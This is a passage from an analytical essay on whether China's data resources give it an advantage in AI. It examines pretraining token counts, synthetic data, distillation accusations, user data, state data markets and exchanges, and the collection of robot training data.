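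The newest technical reports don't settle the question. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, the larger of its two models, and mentions a bigger multilingual collection, but doesn't give shares by language. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, reports 28.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained its model on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports further training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes that Alibaba had published no technical report for its Qwen3.8 models by November 2026.

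By a rough calculation, Chinese web text could fill only a small part of such a run. The Chinese part of CCI4.0 takes up 5.2 terabytes, or 5.2 trillion bytes. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes and a token often covers one or two characters, so four bytes per token is a reasonable guess. That makes 1.3 trillion tokens, about 4% of the V4-Pro run (perhaps 8% if the published size refers to compressed files). The larger filtered collection of Yu and colleagues, with 420 billion tokens, would fill 1.3%.

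A laboratory that crawls the web itself can find more text than these open collections contain. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the 8.1 trillion tokens used to train its V2 model included about 12% more Chinese than English. That is at most 4.3 trillion Chinese tokens, equal to 13% of the tokens in the V4-Pro run. To reach 60%, DeepSeek would need about 20 trillion, which would be possible only if it had found far more Chinese text since 2024, repeated what it had nearly five times, or added translated and machine-written text. Liu's figure is therefore plausible for smaller training runs but doubtful for the largest.

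### How far Chinese models trail, and what limits them

Chinese models are not far behind the best models, which suggests that the shortage of Chinese text is not crippling. The DeepSeek report estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models in reasoning by about three to six months. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a similar figure for Chinese models that anyone can download. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, finished just behind the American models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many tests, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

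Other estimates compare test scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. A small gap in scores can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks, because scores bunch together as a test gets too easy. The trend may also have reversed. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

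Ahmed's reasons are export controls on chips, a Chinese chip industry that is still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. The companies' reports also discuss computing power more than text. The GLM-5 team names the amount of computation required and the difficulty of real-world tasks as the "primary bottlenecks" for language models. DeepSeek's report focuses largely on reducing the computation needed to process long texts. With an input of a million tokens, its new model uses 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%.

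Chinese policy researchers complain about data more often than companies do. In *Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models*, Li, Feng and Huang (2024) find that China's text collections fall short in quantity and quality, and propose a national platform to manage them. People who want the state to fund data collections have a reason to stress the shortage. But companies also have reasons to keep quiet about it, since disclosing their text sources could invite copyright claims. Their technical reports are therefore better evidence of scarce computing power than of plentiful data.

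### What replaces human text

Developers can make up for some of the text they lack with synthetic data, which come from a model or a simulation instead of from people. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers faced a similar shortage. They used openly available models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens for a training run of 19.7 trillion. In the later phases, synthetic text made up as much as 64% of the training data. Moonshot generated examples of a model using software tools, a process people rarely write down step by step.

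Synthetic text doesn't always work, however. Yu and colleagues had a model write 15 million textbook chapters, stories and guides in Chinese, using encyclopedia entries and technical blogs as starting points. A small model trained on them scored only slightly better than one trained on unfiltered web text, which the researchers blamed on repetitive style and too much formatting. DeepSeek filters mass-produced machine-generated text out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose variety and accuracy. GLM-5's developers kept synthetic text out of their mathematics and science data.

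Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids part of this problem. The model tries a mathematics problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For code, the program can run the model's answer against tests. The model produces its own examples, and the checker keeps errors from accumulating. Matt Sheehan raised a similar possibility in 2019, using the example of AlphaGo Zero.

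DeepSeek used this method to train separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, and then taught a single model to imitate all of them. GLM-5 went through three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, carrying out long tasks and general use. This kind of training needs good problems, reliable checkers and a great deal of computing power, but not a large population, so the main constraint becomes chips rather than data. It works less well for tasks without a clear right answer, such as comforting a friend or writing an essay.

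### Distillation and the accusations

DeepSeek distilled its own expert models, but a company can also distill a rival's model by sending it thousands or millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. These answers can replace expensive expert annotation because they already contain worked solutions. They also give the new model some of the benefit of data it never had.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. US federal agencies later accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), though analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. In July, the Chinese commerce ministry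 said that "many" American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The complaints differ in that Chinese companies often release their models for anyone to download, while Anthropic sells access under terms that forbid such copying.

It is hard to say how much distillation contributed. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, argues that American companies overstate its role, since their own figures show minimal access by DeepSeek. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, but some 13 million to MiniMax, so the argument doesn't cover every company. Even a small number of exchanges can have a large effect. A few hundred thousand well-chosen solutions are a tiny amount of data compared with 33 trillion tokens of pretraining text, but they can matter a lot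 in the later stages of training, which use far less data.

If distillation did matter a great deal, that would be evidence against a Chinese data advantage, because Chinese companies would be relying on the output of American models for something Chinese data could not supply.

### What user data still add

User data help most after pretraining, while a company is improving its product. When a programmer accepts a model's code, rewrites it or gives up, the company gets a free label of the kind Lee had in mind, showing whether the answer was good. These labels also cover tasks that no automatic checker can grade.

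Chinese companies have a lot of this material. Daily AI use in China reached 140 trillion tokens by March 2026, according to figures published by the Fujian government (2026). That daily total is more than four times the number of tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. In a survey reported by China Daily (2025), more than 90% of Chinese users preferred domestic models, so most of this activity probably stays with Chinese companies.

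The comparison with pretraining overstates the value of the total, though, because much of it consists of the models' own output and of instructions that software sends repeatedly. Companies also need separate consent to train on sensitive messages. American companies collect chat logs too, from users in many more countries. No public study measures how much chat logs improve a model, so most of the value may come from the first few million conversations.

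Collecting user data also takes computing power, because a company has to run its model for every person who uses it. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it was short of computing power, according to the newsletter *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

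## Whether China can pool its industrial and robot data

Chat logs stay with the company that runs the chatbot, and most records from factories, hospitals and warehouses also stay with their owners. China, the world's largest manufacturer, produces a great many of these records. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission see the remaining advantage in such data, which are scarce because crawlers cannot collect them as they collect public text.

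In the staff's account, a warehouse that installs robots could package and sell the data they record to improve robots elsewhere. Chinese factories installed more industrial robots over the previous five years than factories in all other countries combined, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. But most of these robots are fixed machines built for one task. A welding arm that repeats the same path produces nearly identical records, which are of little use for training a model. Even useful records help only their owner unless the owner shares them.

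### Why data stay with their owners

A log of failed welds would show a rival where a parts maker's process is weak and how the company fixed it. Chinese companies treat such records as a competitive advantage, and the big technology companies have been especially wary of state-run data exchanges since the crackdown that began in 2020. *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (He and Arcesati, 2023) notes that Didi and the payments company Ant had both reportedly resisted requests to share customer data with the government. Ant then had to share its consumer credit data with a joint venture in which the central bank had a stake. So Diane Staheli is right that Beijing can compel a company to hand over data. Compelling thousands of manufacturers is much harder, because officials would first have to find out what data each one holds, and a company that shares under orders has little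 reason to clean its records.

Even companies willing to share their data run into incompatible formats. Two factories may log the same fault under different codes, or one may take a reading every second and the other once a shift. Someone has to reconcile the records before a model can learn from both. This is part of what Matt Sheehan meant by data quality, where he ranked China behind the United States.

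It is also unclear who owns the data. A taxi ride produces data about the driver, the passenger and the platform, and all three could hold a copy. He and Arcesati point out that China's civil code treats property as exclusive, which doesn't fit something that several parties can use at once. A company that sells data therefore can't be sure that its right to do so will last. If the data turns out to include personal information or anything a ministry grades as "important" under the Data Security Law (DSL), the company also risks a penalty that it would have avoided by not selling.

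Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, said on the Trivium China Podcast in July 2026 that data remains harder to buy than land. Someone who wants records of shipping-container movements has no obvious place to look, no comparable prices and no public registry of ownership, all of which exist for an acre of forest. Buyers also want to inspect data before they pay, but once they have seen a file they can copy it. Some exchanges address this with federated learning, in which each owner trains the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers, so the records never leave those computers.

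Government departments hoard data as well. In 2016, then-premier Li Keqiang said they held more than 80% of the country's data. Before 2023, about 15 local administrations managed data with little or no coordination, according to He and Arcesati.

American manufacturers have most of the same reasons not to share their records, so China would gain an advantage only if its government were better at overcoming this reluctance.

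### How the state tries to join them up

In April 2020, the Chinese leadership named data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Schaefer explains that this makes the state responsible for ensuring that companies can get data, much as it runs the registries and courts that let them buy land. She thinks it is unclear whether the state needs to intervene, since companies were already trading data without its help.

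The Data Twenty Articles, a policy issued in December 2022, set aside the question of who owns data. It divides the rights to a data set into a right to hold it, a right to process and use it, and a right to sell products made from it. A railway, for instance, could keep its maintenance records and license a software company to train a fault detector on them and sell the detector. China treats urban land similarly: the state owns it and companies lease it.

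The National Data Administration (NDA), founded in 2023 under the state planning agency, took over the economic side of data policy and left security to the internet regulator. In July 2026 the NDA published trial rules for registering the new rights. A separate scheme registers processed data sets as intellectual property, but China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026) explains that registration doesn't confer ownership of the raw data either.

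Data exchanges, most of them state-controlled, are marketplaces meant to bring buyers and sellers of data together. The first opened in Guiyang in 2015 with a target of 20 billion yuan in trades a year, but by 2020 it was trading less than 5 million. He and Arcesati describe the exchanges of that period as "empty shells". A second wave has opened since 2021 in richer cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen. These exchanges check sellers, register contracts and refer customers to firms that clean data or review it for legal problems. In May 2024, 24 exchanges agreed to adopt common names and procedures.

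China also changed its accounting rules. Since January 2024, a Chinese company that spends 10 million yuan building a data set for its own use has been able to record it as an asset at that cost. American and international rules generally treat the money as an expense, which lowers that year's profit. By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of data, according to the commission. Another 417 unlisted companies had recorded data by March 2026, and more than 300 of them belonged to local governments. The new rules give companies a reason to find out what data they have, but not much reason to share it. The listed companies classed most of these assets as data to use themselves or license, and only a small part as goods for sale. The recorded value reflects what the data cost to produce, which may have little to do with how useful it is.

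Once data were on the books, companies began to borrow against them. By May 2026 they had issued 20 billion yuan of securities backed by data, though in most cases the money to repay investors came from other income. Regulators stopped approving new ones in June because the underwriting was weak and local governments were using the securities to get around their debt limits. This suggests that at least some of the enthusiasm for data assets had more to do with borrowing than with AI.

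### What the trade figures show

According to the commission, the share of China's data trade that goes through an exchange or is registered with one rose from under 5% in 2021 to about 20% in 2024. He and Arcesati cite an official figure of 2% for 2021, so the starting point is uncertain. This apparent rapid progress is hard to reconcile with the exchanges' own results.

Xinhua's *China's 2024 data market transaction volume tops 160 billion yuan* (2025) gives the NDA's estimate of the whole market, 20% of which is 32 billion yuan. But Shenzhen's exchange, apparently the busiest, handled 5 billion yuan in 2023, and Guiyang's and Beijing's handled about 2 billion each. The figures the commission collected for 16 exchanges add up to only about 37 billion yuan, and most of them cover several years. These figures are incomplete and stop at different dates, but they are hard to reconcile with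 32 billion yuan for 2024 alone. The most likely explanation is that many companies sell data directly to a customer and then register the contract with an exchange. Such sales count towards the 20% even though the exchange did not match the buyer and seller.

More recent estimates put the whole market above 200 billion yuan a year (about $30 billion). *China's data economy hits 6.78tr yuan amid AI boom* (2026), published by the government investment site Invest in China, puts the data economy at 6.78 trillion yuan. That is more than thirty times the value of data sales, so it must include much more than those sales.

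Most companies still trade data through private contracts rather than exchanges, so weak exchanges don't prove that companies keep their data to themselves. ChinaTechNews' *AI Drives Systemic Expansion of China's National Data Infrastructure, Experts Say* (2026) reports an NDA survey in which the share of leading companies that train models on outside data rose from 54% to 74% in a year. This is probably the best evidence that Chinese companies are starting to pool data, but it is fairly weak evidence that factories are doing so, because "outside data" could include text bought from a publisher or a free collection from the web.

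The record on government data is mixed too. Local and provincial governments had published 478,205 data sets by 2025, and companies in Wuhan have used public traffic data to plan medicine deliveries. But 85% of the data on open government platforms were incomplete as of 2023, and a missing column can make a table useless for training a model.

### Counting petabytes

As well as relying on trade, the NDA works with 26 ministries to build data sets for particular industries. The data sets it calls high-quality held more than 500 petabytes in September 2025 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). By the end of June 2026, there were about 120,000 of them, holding 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) describes the agency's draft plan to go further by 2028. The plan covers manufacturing,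 energy, health care, self-driving cars and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a body such as a humanoid robot.

These totals are a poor measure of how useful the data are. At four bytes per token, the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro would take up about 0.13 petabytes. The official collection is about 12,000 times as large, but nobody would expect a model to learn 12,000 times as much from it. Much of the difference is probably video and sensor readings, which take up far more space than text. The average data set in the collection, at 13 terabytes, is about as large as a year of footage from one high-definition security camera, which may show little of use. Most data aren't worth keeping. China produced 41 zettabytes in 2024, according to iSHARE's *Asia's Data Giant* (2026), but had only about 2 zettabytes in storage.

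The total also grew by more than 60% between March and June 2026. Collecting and cleaning new records that fast is hard, so some of the growth may come from officials counting existing files. The number of data sets that pass the NDA's "AI-ready" standard would be a much more informative measure than the number of petabytes. The standard grades a data set on whether developers can use it with little preparation and whether it measurably improves a model.

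### Robots as a test case

Robots offer a good test of the commission staff's argument, because their training data are scarce everywhere and China makes most of the world's humanoid robots. To learn to pick up a cup, a robot needs camera images matched, moment by moment, with the angles of its joints, the force of its grip and what its fingers touch. Online videos show people picking up cups but don't record the forces, so companies have to make most of the data themselves. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* describes a large training centre in Beijing where each robot has its own trainer, who steers it by remote control while a computer records the movements. Elsewhere, people produce training data by folding laundry in motion-capture suits.

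The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, estimates that a general model for robots needs about 10 million hours of real training data. ChinaTechNews' *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (2026) compares this with the 100,000 to 1 million hours of high-quality data thought to exist worldwide. The worldwide estimate may be out of date or based on a stricter definition than companies use, because Maniformer, a subsidiary of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, alone reports more than a million hours, recorded without robots. Such recordings are cheaper, but a developer has to translate human hand movements into those of a machine with different joints.

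China could probably record 10 million hours in a year, since that would take 5,000 robots working 2,000 hours each. China shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about 80% of the world's total, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). It could also hire 5,000 trainers more cheaply than the United States could, so Kai-Fu Lee's point about low wages applies here too. Getting enough variety would be harder, and it matters because 10 million hours of sorting the same parcels would not teach a robot to help an old man out of a chair.

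The government is paying for much of the recording. More than 70 training grounds were open in 18 provincial-level regions by the end of June 2026, and another 46 were under construction or planned, according to Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says* (2026). About 86% have areas that imitate factory work. Under a national plan launched in June, each province is to pick at least 20 real settings where robots can train. Sharing a site can save a lot of money. The founder of a robot company in Hangzhou told Xinhua that the training data for a single use used to cost tens of millions of yuan.

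But robot makers interviewed for Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) said the quality of the data they buy is inconsistent. Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robot company Unbounded Dynamics, said that training facilities lack the complexity of real factories and shops. Several companies have responded by recording their own data, which recreates the fragmentation that the facilities were supposed to reduce. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, however, has released a data set that anyone can use and has supplied nearly 30,000 hours of recordings to outside customers.

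Sharing is also difficult because robots differ. A recording from an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper doesn't show how to move a five-fingered hand, and MERICS finds little standardisation in either hardware or software. In September 2026, the NDA promised common standards for robot data about ten days after seven companies asked for them. A separate industry standard on the quality of robot data was due to take effect on 1 November. It is too early to know whether companies will follow these standards.

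The best data come from robots doing real jobs. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the Chinese company Robotera, told Yicai Global that a robot needs to reach about 70 points out of 100 before customers will let it work, and that it can then improve on the job. Many Chinese humanoids have not reached that level. The founder of UBTech, a leading maker, has said that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. China makes many humanoids, but they will produce much less useful data if most of them stay in laboratories and training grounds.

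### The American side

American companies are collecting robot data too. Generalist AI, a start-up, announced in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of real-world recordings and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That is less than Maniformer's total, but the two companies may count hours differently, and neither total measures how varied the recordings are. No public count covers all the companies in either country, so it isn't possible to say which country has more robot data.

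Pooling doesn't require a state programme either. In 2023, Google DeepMind and 33 academic laboratories combined recordings from 22 types of robot in a collection called Open X-Embodiment. In tests on five common robots, a model trained on the combined data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods laboratories had developed for their own machines. This suggests that pooled robot data are valuable even when the robots differ. But the collection is public, so Chinese developers can use it too.

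The United States also leads in the software that learns from the data. Google DeepMind pioneered models that turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements, and MERICS finds that Chinese companies are still catching up. Many of them train robots in simulations built with tools from the American company Nvidia. If these simulations improve, developers will need to record fewer hours in the real world, which would reduce the value of China's training grounds.

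Self-driving cars show that a large company may not need pooling. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance system, and the company can learn from their cars without rivals' data. Large Chinese carmakers can do the same with their own fleets. They would gain more from pooling if they all shared recordings of their rarest and most dangerous situations, but those are also the recordings they have the most reason to keep to themselves.
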